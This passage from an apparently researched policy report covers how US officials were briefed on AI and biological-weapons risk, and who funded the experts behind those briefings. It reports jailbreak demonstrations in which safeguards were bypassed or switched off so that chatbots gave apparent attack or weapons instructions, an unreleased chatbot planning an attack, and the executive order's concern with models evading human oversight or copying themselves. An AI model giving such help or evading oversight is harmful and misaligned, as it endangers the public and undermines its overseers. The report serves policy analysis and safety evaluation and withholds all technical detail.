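Later briefers used software instead of test tubes. CivAI, a non-profit that builds demonstrations of what AI can do, says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023. Its government briefings have covered biological risks and elections, among other subjects. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app by CivAI's co-founder Lucas Hansen that bypassed the safeguards of popular chatbots and got them to give what appeared to be step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons. TIME was right to write "appeared", because neither a reporter nor most officials could judge whether the instructions would work.

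The House of Representatives held a larger event on 22 April 2026, when its Homeland Security Committee invited every member to a closed session with researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which the Department of Homeland Security funds. Nickel (2026) reported in the Politico article *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that members could type their own questions into American and foreign models whose ability to refuse had been switched off. The researchers hid the models' names.

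NCITE also presented a controlled comparison. Its researchers had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave instructions. Unlike the 2023 briefing, the comparison isolated the effect of the safeguards, but it did not test how good the plan was or whether an attacker could have found the same advice elsewhere.

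Members described the session to reporters the same day and under their own names, so the public record of it is better than that of the test tubes. Representative Gabe Evans said the altered models answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. He could judge some of that answer from experience because it covered where to find members of Congress, but hardly anyone in the room could have checked the instructions for a nuclear bomb.

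Members said the session was mostly about terrorist acts such as bombings and mass shootings, and Nickel's report does not mention biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings that week on hacking and the security of critical infrastructure, according to a committee aide quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By then biology was one of several dangers officials heard about in private, and it was not the main one, at least that week.

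### OpenAI's briefings on biodefence

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI researchers determined that the company's models were close to being able to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration on biology, partly to offer its help, and in July it invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss how AI could aid biological defence. These details come from *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

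On 29 May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme under which it pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-sciences model, to build tools such as early-warning systems for outbreaks. It also opened the model to selected government agencies. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported that the company had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the approach. OpenAI told him this "on background", which usually means that a reporter may use the information but not name its source. OpenAI's public announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, does not mention the briefing.

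It is plausible that the meeting happened, because the company needed agencies to sign up. It is unknown what the officials asked, or whether they heard more about the danger or the product. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing one anonymous person familiar with the meetings, described a further "string of briefings" on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and about six agencies.

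A company that briefs officials about a danger and also offers them a defence against it has an interest in their taking both seriously. Officials can allow for that if they have their own experts or hear from others. Griffin found in 2024 that many people wanted smaller AI companies included in the discussions, especially those that work with biological data, because the biggest firms were doing most of the talking. The government's own expertise then shrank. Former officials told the Post anonymously that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. They said that under Trump there were times when nobody there worked on it full-time, and that the staff who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks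 was "clear and ongoing", but did not address the questions about staffing.

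## Briefing officials when the details are dangerous to share

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Anyone who warns officials about AI and biological weapons faces this problem, because the best proof that a chatbot gives dangerous advice is the advice itself.

A briefer who withholds a recipe as too dangerous implies that it works, or comes close, since publishing one that does not work would do little harm. Officials cannot check whether the recipe works without seeing it.

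### From bird flu to chatbots

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The natural virus did not spread reliably between people, but it had killed about half of those with confirmed infections. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, and a moratorium on such research followed (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). But journals published both papers in 2012.

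Opponents of publication feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Supporters replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Seven years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the argument largely unresolved. They also warned that late attempts to keep something secret can backfire, because bad actors can learn what experts fear from a public row over whether to release information. Fouchier had described his work to a conference before the board gave its advice.

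Warnings can have the same effect without any technical detail. Lewis and colleagues cite accounts that al-Qaeda started its biological programme because Americans seemed so worried about bioterrorism. By that reasoning, a Senate hearing on how AI might help terrorists make biological weapons also carries some risk.

A fact's danger depends on who might use it. If the only likely attackers are a few skilled people, they probably know the easy facts already, and publishing those facts mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, even a fact that any biologist could work out may give them a step they would never have managed themselves. Amodei's warning to the Senate was about unskilled attackers, so the presence of information in textbooks is a weaker argument for sharing it openly than it sounds.

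Later writers applied the idea to AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that testers may spread a dangerous ability by showing how to draw it out of a model. Test results can also show a company that it is falling behind and tempt it to neglect safety to catch up. By 2026 the concern had extended to training data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, had co-written a paper calling for controls on access to the riskiest biological data.

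### What briefers hold back

Officials who read only Amodei's public testimony, and did not accept his offer of a private briefing, could confirm that Anthropic had done a study with biosecurity experts. They had to take on trust how large the danger was and how fast it was growing.

Casagrande, whose company did the testing, released more details five months later in what he called "a high-level summary of what can be shared publicly". His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because chatbots' answers vary. The models got almost all of them right at least some of the time. The team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. Those versions did significantly worse.

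Amodei's public testimony had included no such comparison. Casagrande did not date the test, so Amodei may not have had the result in July. But Casagrande included it in a public statement in December, which suggests that a good deal can be said about a trend without helping an attacker. He gave no scores, and he did not say whether he left out other details because they were dangerous or because they were confidential to the AI developers paying for the work.

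The questions remained unpublished. Besides the hazard, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives a practical reason for this, which is that a test no longer indicates risk once developers train a model to pass it. An official can judge from Casagrande's list of topics whether the questions covered the right subjects, but can't tell from outside whether they were hard or whether the graders marked the answers fairly. A government biologist who saw even five of the questions in private could form a view in an afternoon.

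Studies that use harmless stand-ins avoid much of this secrecy. In a 2025 trial, for example, novices worked with a stand-in virus, so the researchers could safely publish their methods. The official can read the whole study and ask a statistician about it, but has to accept that the stand-in resembles the real thing and that people who can do the safe task could also do the dangerous one.

Researchers have also used stand-ins to test the software that screens DNA orders. According to The New York Times, a study in *Science* found that AI tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that the software missed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the guest Richard Moulange called an experiment of this kind about as close to proof as anyone would get "in an unclassified setting". *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends taking as few steps as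 possible towards a real biological hazard and leaving anything further to professionals working under security classification.

### The New York Times transcripts

In April 2026 The New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. The reporters had to decide how much of each conversation to print. They named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and described what the chats were about, but did not reproduce the instructions.

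The most alarming story came from David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, who had tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker. He said it had planned an attack for him, including details he had not thought to ask about. The newspaper left out the pathogen's name and other specifics at his request, and it could not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Withholding the details of the attack protects the public from an attacker, but officials who read the story also can't tell which company to call, and that omission protects only the company.

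To make up for what they left out, the reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The reporters also printed the companies' replies and the sceptics' view that making a virus takes years of practice, and they disclosed that the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright.

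The companies said the chats were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Readers could not judge that claim because the newspaper had cut the details. They also could not tell how many conversations had produced nothing of interest, since the article gives no count. But the selection may also understate the danger, because Esvelt withheld some chats that he thought too dangerous to share even with reporters.

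Removing details may offer less protection than it used to. One misuse that Casagrande and more than 20 biosecurity experts identified in 2023 was using an AI model to reconstruct details removed from a sensitive scientific document.

### Classified channels

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how states use AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that what developers disclose should depend on who receives it. Only government would receive descriptions of the developers' biological tests, including the methods and the testers' skills.

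The best-documented recent case of secret testing concerns hacking. In 2026, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems, and it found weaknesses. The public knows this from one unnamed official quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The agencies could check their own computers to see whether the weaknesses were real, so they did not have to take much on Anthropic's word. A classified briefing on biology offers less certainty, because even if the official sees the full transcript and the pathogen's name, nobody can tell from a transcript whether the organism would grow.

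Secrecy law can also keep information from reaching the government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out that an outside tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. Companies may stay quiet because they fear leaks and damage to their reputation.

### One finding in three wordings

Suppose soufflés were dangerous and a company had tested whether its chatbot helps beginners bake them. The company might report the result in these three ways.

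| Setting | Wording |
|---|---|
| Public statement | "Our research suggests that AI could soon help untrained people past a difficult step in baking. We have added safeguards." |
| Private meeting | "Twenty beginners used our chatbot and twenty used a search engine. Nine of the chatbot group produced a soufflé that rose, against four of the others. Most of the help came at one step, which we would rather not name." |
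| Classified setting | "The step is folding in the egg whites. The chatbot looked at users' photographs and told them when to stop. Here are the forty transcripts, the marking scheme and the model for you to try." |

Someone who hears only the public statement can check almost nothing. An official in the private meeting can calculate that, if the chatbot made no difference, a gap of five or more between two groups of twenty would occur by chance about one time in six, so the result is suggestive at best. An official with clearance can bring in a pastry chef, find out whether an ordinary cookbook gives the same advice, and repeat the trial.

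The company could have included the second version's figures in its public statement. They would not help anyone bake a soufflé, and they would have made the finding less alarming. Real briefers often have the same choice. The number of people tested, the comparison group and the error rate are what a sceptic most needs, and they are usually much safer to publish than the biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that developers' reports frequently fail to convey how limited the tests are.

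### Who can check a secret claim

A working set of instructions is the evidence most likely to persuade an official, but nobody should publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot test it, and AI companies often hold it. A company may benefit from raising alarm or from playing a danger down, and it largely decides what to tell the government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, quotes a policy in which one developer says only that it would "aim to share" relevant information if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk.

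Critics say that secrecy shields weak claims. In one example from 2013, researchers reported a new type of a well-known toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, so that nobody could copy it. Other laboratories eventually obtained samples and found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that existing antitoxins did neutralise it. Lewis and colleagues describe the original researchers as trying to act responsibly, but the secrecy limited who could work on a treatment and made the danger harder to assess.

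Secrecy can also protect weak reassurances from scrutiny. CivAI, the non-profit that shows officials chatbots giving weapons advice, told TIME that its demonstration had shocked senior congressional staff. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had assured them that safeguards prevented such behaviour. The lobbyists may have been thinking of newer models, since the version TIME saw used older ones. Google, which made one of those, said it could not verify research it had not been able to review. CivAI answered that independent experts had found the chatbots' steps "by and large correct", but TIME did not name the experts.

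Defenders of withholding details reply that claims can be checked without publishing everything, for instance by trusted reviewers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude might have contributed to biological weapons. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, 2026) reports that two former officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Weber spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said of one case that the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon. Weber may have seen more than the public did, or drawn a bolder conclusion from the same text. Endorsements are much more useful when reviewers also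 state what they were allowed to see.

Government testers have less reason to please a company. AI companies have voluntarily given US and British government institutes access to their models, and OpenAI's work with them has covered chemical and biological risks, as CyberScoop reported. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* (2026) reports that a White House plan to test models up to 30 days before release was also voluntary that August, and that officials had not published the full details of their methods. Governments can suppress findings too. A participant in one unpublished federal test of AI models suspected that officials had withheld the report for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

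In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for attacks with explosives or on the electrical grid. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The GAO's public table lists the results under letters instead of product names. The GAO also said that the chatbots provided no new information but did add speed. This method is a much better check than a demonstration on a briefer's laptop, but it would be hard to repeat safely for biology.

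Trials offer another way to check what officials are told, and published ones have already tempered it. Casagrande told senators about a preliminary trial, run by RAND with his company, in which teams with a chatbot planned the practical side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed two small studies published by early 2024 and reported no statistically significant improvement in planning in either. One of them was probably the finished RAND trial. The two accounts may not conflict, because an advantage on one part of the task can disappear in an overall score, but senators who heard only the first would have had a stronger impression of how much chatbots help.

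Researchers can make trials more trustworthy by preregistering them, which means recording in advance what they will measure and how. If the plan is hazardous, they can publish a hash of it instead, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single comma changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. After the trial, a reviewer with clearance reads the secret plan, recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

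A matching hash proves that the researchers did not alter the plan after seeing the results, but the plan may still be poor. A company could also register ten trials and reveal only the most convenient one, so the reviewer would need to see all ten.

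## The specialists, think tanks and funders behind the warning

Officials who could not check secret claims about AI and biological weapons had to decide how much to trust the people who made the claims. Most of these people were biosecurity specialists or worked for research organisations, and many had served in government. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded much of the organisations' work on AI and biology, and its main donor had also invested in Anthropic. Journalists and a Republican senator asked whether officials were getting expert advice or lobbying.

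### Why officials listened to biologists

Casagrande had searched for biological weapons for the United Nations long before he tested a chatbot. Panjabi had worked on outbreaks at the White House. Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who said a chatbot had planned an attack for him, had served on the federal board that advised against publishing the bird flu papers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had worked on bioterrorism since before the anthrax letters. In June 2001 it helped stage Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials responded to an imaginary smallpox attack.

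An official who wanted to know whether such people were reliable could ask a colleague who had worked with them. White House security jobs normally require a clearance, so people who had held these jobs knew how agencies handle secret information and whom to call. Esvelt, a laboratory scientist, had less of this background. According to both published accounts, someone else took the test tubes to the meeting next door to the White House.

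Bengio and Russell were at least as eminent in their own field, but an official who heard their warning about loss of control had no experienced colleague to ask about it. Loss of control had also never happened, whereas Casagrande was warning about a new tool for a crime that agencies already worked to prevent.

Experience with weapons qualifies someone to judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct, but it helps less in predicting how fast chatbots will improve. Amodei's forecast depended on the pace of that improvement.

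Anthropic was also Casagrande's client, and companies like his, Gryphon Scientific, would get more work if governments made testing compulsory. But he reported that his client's product could be dangerous, and he acknowledged to senators the lack of large comparative experiments. Running those experiments would also be work for companies like his.

### Alstott's testimony

Two people at RAND knew both AI and biosecurity from government service. Matheny, RAND's head, had overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Jeff Alstott had worked there with him, and before that had managed research programmes for the US intelligence agencies, including on AI and biosecurity. In April 2023 Matheny told lawmakers that people could use large AI models to develop "very capable biological weapons", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber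 experts warn* (2023).

Alstott testified on 19 September to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In his written statement, he described existing AI models as "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. He warned that without safeguards, AI would eventually enable one person to kill millions. He added that machines for making DNA were also getting cheaper and more widespread. Unlike Amodei in July, he asked for rules on synthetic DNA as well as on AI.

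Alstott's written statement was firm about the danger, but he was more cautious when senators questioned him, according to the official record, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The week before, the chair, Maggie Hassan, had heard a researcher tell senators that his team had got Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon, using $800 and a few hours. She asked Alstott whether there was a risk of bad actors doing such things. He said there was, but that his organisation, RAND, was "in the process of identifying what the size of that risk is today". It had not yet finished an experiment comparing teams that had AI with teams that did not.

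Alstott gave a reason for expecting the danger to grow. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to get the nuclear material, he said, but in a pandemic the victims' own cells make more of the virus, so knowledge had been the last barrier. He explains well why a contagious disease is a special kind of weapon, but he leaves out the tacit knowledge needed to produce the first live virus.

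Another witness, Dewey Murdick, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and now headed CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He doubted that chatbots made much difference, because "the information barrier is already extremely low". He thought other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably more urgent.

Senator Mitt Romney's reaction to testimony from Alstott and others is weak evidence that biology in particular had alarmed him. Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which treats Alstott's message as effective, quotes Romney as saying that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But according to the hearing record, Romney had described himself as more terrified of AI than hopeful about it before any witness spoke. The testimony he then heard also covered drones,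 forged videos and quantum computers.

Romney then said that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and that senators probably couldn't turn them into a bill. Legislators in that position depend on outsiders who can write rules.

### How much of the order came from RAND

President Biden signed his executive order on AI 41 days after the hearing. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, repeated the report and added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Both accounts can be true, because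 an adviser can write a recommendation as a draft clause.

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The table compares the testimony with section 4 of the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners had to report them. Officials were to propose reporting and identity checks for foreign customers only. Section 4 did not oblige owners to secure their clusters |
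| Developers must protect their most powerful models from theft | Developers had to tell the government what protection they had |
| Independent assessors must examine those models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers had to report the results of safety tests. Officials gained no power to hold a model back |
| Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbour in which to share safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
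| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers | Officials were to write a framework encouraging such checks, and agencies were to make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that followed it |
| Sellers must screen orders above a set length, such as 50 DNA base pairs | The same framework covered screening, with no set length |

Section 4 therefore dealt with five of Alstott's six subjects, and on each it required less than he had recommended. Cruz was right that the order broadly resembled Alstott's recommendations but wrong that it captured all six. By Cruz's count in another document, the whole order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, so the six recommendations could account for only a small part of it.

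The closest match between Alstott's proposals and the order is the threshold of 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Alstott suggested that the rules on theft should apply to models trained with more than that, and the order used the same figure to decide which models developers had to report. An identical threshold is better evidence of a connection than a shared interest in computer security. Still, 10^26 was a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above the computing used to train the largest models of the day, and Alstott may have taken it from a White House draft. The figures for computing clusters differ. Alstott gave the example of 10,000 advanced chips, while reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have taken several times as many of the best chips of 2023.

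Some of the ideas, such as DNA screening, were much older than Alstott's testimony. Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center on biological threats, told VentureBeat that companies had already promised the White House that they would secure their models. He said neither he nor his centre had worked directly on the order or known about it, although their research might have indirectly influenced parts of it.

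RAND clearly helped with the order, but the public evidence does not show which sentences its staff wrote or what the White House would have done without their help. Dated drafts that name their writers would largely settle both points. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to identify everyone who had worked on the order.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement consider pandemics and advanced AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

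Open Philanthropy made three large gifts to RAND in 2023, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. In April it gave $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. In May it made a gift for biosecurity. Politico put the amount at $10 million, an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page on the gift listed $14 million, and *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy*, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, now lists $16.5 million. In October, the month of the executive order, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

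These gifts total $32.5 million by the latest figures, about twice what Politico and Cruz reported. RAND may not have had all of it before Biden signed the order, since the foundation seems to have added to the biosecurity gift later. The October date does not establish when the two sides agreed on the gift, though it looks suggestive.

Open Philanthropy funded RAND, CSET, the Johns Hopkins centre and CNAS, so officials who consulted all four would have heard from organisations with a common funder. CSET, which Matheny had founded, received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. The Johns Hopkins centre received $20.2 million over three years from 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security*. CNAS received several grants.

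The foundation also had ties to the AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April gift to RAND, then sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario.

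A spokesman for the foundation told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust's five members have no financial stake in the company, and they can choose and remove some of its directors and, in time, most of them. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest. Matheny could not profit from it, but a trustee may still want the company to succeed, and he joined while the White House was preparing an order that would affect Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that his term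 would end in December 2023. Cruz still described him as a member in September 2024, which was probably out of date.

Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong. Moskovitz and Tuna funded it, and it gave OpenAI a grant. The letter is useful for its references to other documents. Cruz's main concern was that the government would use AI rules to censor speech, but none of Alstott's six recommendations was about speech.

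### Fellows in government offices

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. In January 2022 it committed about $2.9 million (Good Ventures, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*) to a fellowship that trained people and placed them in AI or biosecurity policy jobs. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate non-profit. By October 2023 Horizon fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees and several senators. US law allows non-profits to pay the fellows' salaries.

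The senators included Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, but his office said the fellow had limited involvement in AI policy and worked mostly on a commission on biotechnology. Blumenthal, the only senator who had asked about biological weapons at Amodei's hearing, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico did not report when the fellow started or what advice the fellow gave, so its reporting does not show whether the fellow influenced his questions. Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions.

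Remco Zwetsloot, who headed Horizon, told Politico that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" but also welcomed ideological diversity. A fellowship described that way will attract people who already worry about catastrophes, even if it does not test their beliefs.

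In 2024 Cruz asked four federal agencies about staff on loan from outside organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* notes that agencies did not have to report these arrangements to the government's personnel office, which made them hard for the public to count. The money for these salaries did not always come from an outside funder. According to documents the Washington Examiner obtained, Georgetown University paid the salary of Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET to the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His best-known work there was on limiting chip exports to China, which has little to do with biology.

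### Influence campaign or ordinary advice

Critics see these ties as part of one campaign. A billionaire with a stake in an AI company funded the think tanks that wrote the policy and some of the staff who advised senators on it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy for the White House, complained to Politico that "it's all kind of hidden". He and others also feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing.

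The critics' best documentary evidence is an email that Alstott sent to members of another policy network in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift that year. It contained a plan for the government to license advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and he asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not final. Circulating a draft is normal, but Alstott apparently considered this one ready to show to congressional staff.

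Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would help large companies because few others could meet the conditions. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals. Both could be right, because a licence that every developer needs keeps newcomers out, while a duty to report models above a very high threshold falls mostly on the biggest companies. The 2023 order imposed a reporting duty and no licence, so it protected those companies from competition much less than Raji feared. Alstott's proposals on synthetic DNA would also have given them little help, since DNA suppliers would have borne the cost.

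RAND's defenders consider all this ordinary. Nevo said of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do." He added that effective altruists had long been among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with much experience in the field was likely to have met them. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, said that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing its findings. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* presents Horizon as an answer to Washington's shortage of technical knowledge. Romney's admission that he could not follow half the recommendations supports that view. Gregory Allen, a former defense official, also told the hearing that the government was short of experts in both AI and biosecurity.

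The people these funders supported disagreed with one another, which suggests that the funders did not dictate a message. Murdick's centre depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, yet he told senators in front of Alstott that the danger from chatbots might be overstated. The companies disagreed too. Altman asked Congress to require licences in May 2023, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed them in June because they looked like "picking winners".

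The dates also make it less likely that the gifts to RAND bought the warning. Matheny told the Senate about AI-designed pathogens on 8 March 2023, before any of that year's three gifts. In its note on the April gift, Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work on technology and security, which suggests that it chose him because it already agreed with him. But before joining RAND, he had founded a centre with the same foundation's money, so the March testimony does not prove that he was independent of it.

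Donors can also have influence without changing anyone's mind. The gifts paid for researchers and for training people who might later work in government. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million, given after July 2024, for the centre that Alstott directed. RAND has since built a larger centre on that one and Nevo's. Its subjects include AI and biology, and RAND says donors support much of the research. Dangers that no wealthy donor cared about had far fewer specialists competing for officials' attention.

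## The 2023 executive order and the fate of its biosecurity provisions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff helped prepare, was in force for less than fifteen months. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, AI companies no longer had to report to the government on their most powerful models. The order's rules on synthetic DNA lasted longer because the White House science office and the agencies that fund research had already put them into their own documents. On 5 November 2026, the Trump administration replaced these rules with a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027.

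### Which models the order covered

The reporting duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition is in section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A model had to have learned from broad data, generally without human labels, and to be useful in many contexts. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples:

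- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in software for powerful cyberattacks
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or concealment

The order included loss of control from the start, in the same definition as biological weapons. The list of dangers begins with "such as", so a model could also qualify by posing some other serious danger. Safeguards did not exempt a model. A chatbot that refused every question about pathogens still counted if the underlying model could answer them, which makes sense because users sometimes get around refusals.

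Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. It told the Commerce Department to make developers describe their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

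- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could find software flaws and help to exploit them
- whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

Self-replication is a loss-of-control risk that Altman had suggested testing for in May 2023. The definition includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the interim list omits them. The government had institutions for those weapons too, so institutions cannot fully explain why the drafters singled out biology. The warnings they had heard that year, which were mostly about biology, probably contributed. The mention of non-state actors also resembles Amodei's warning more than Matheny's, which was largely about China.

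The interim reporting duty covered only tests "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no results to report, which gave it a small reason not to test.

The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. The reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them about biology or self-replication. NIST published draft guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models in July 2024. The guidance covered managing misuse risk, so it left out most of the definition's third example.

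### Two computing thresholds

Officials could not know what a model would be able to do before its developer trained it, so Section 4.2(b) used the amount of computing as a stand-in until the Commerce Department defined something better. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

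The lower threshold was meant for biological design tools, which predict or design molecules. CSET distinguished these tools from chatbots, which someone might use to gather information and plan an attack. Someone could use a design tool to create a new toxin or to alter a dangerous sequence so that screening software fails to detect it. Design tools need much less computing power than a leading chatbot, so the general threshold would not have covered any of them in 2023.

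Evo 2 shows how the thresholds worked. It is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the single letters of DNA. The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Evo 2 a unit of data is one nucleotide, so the total is

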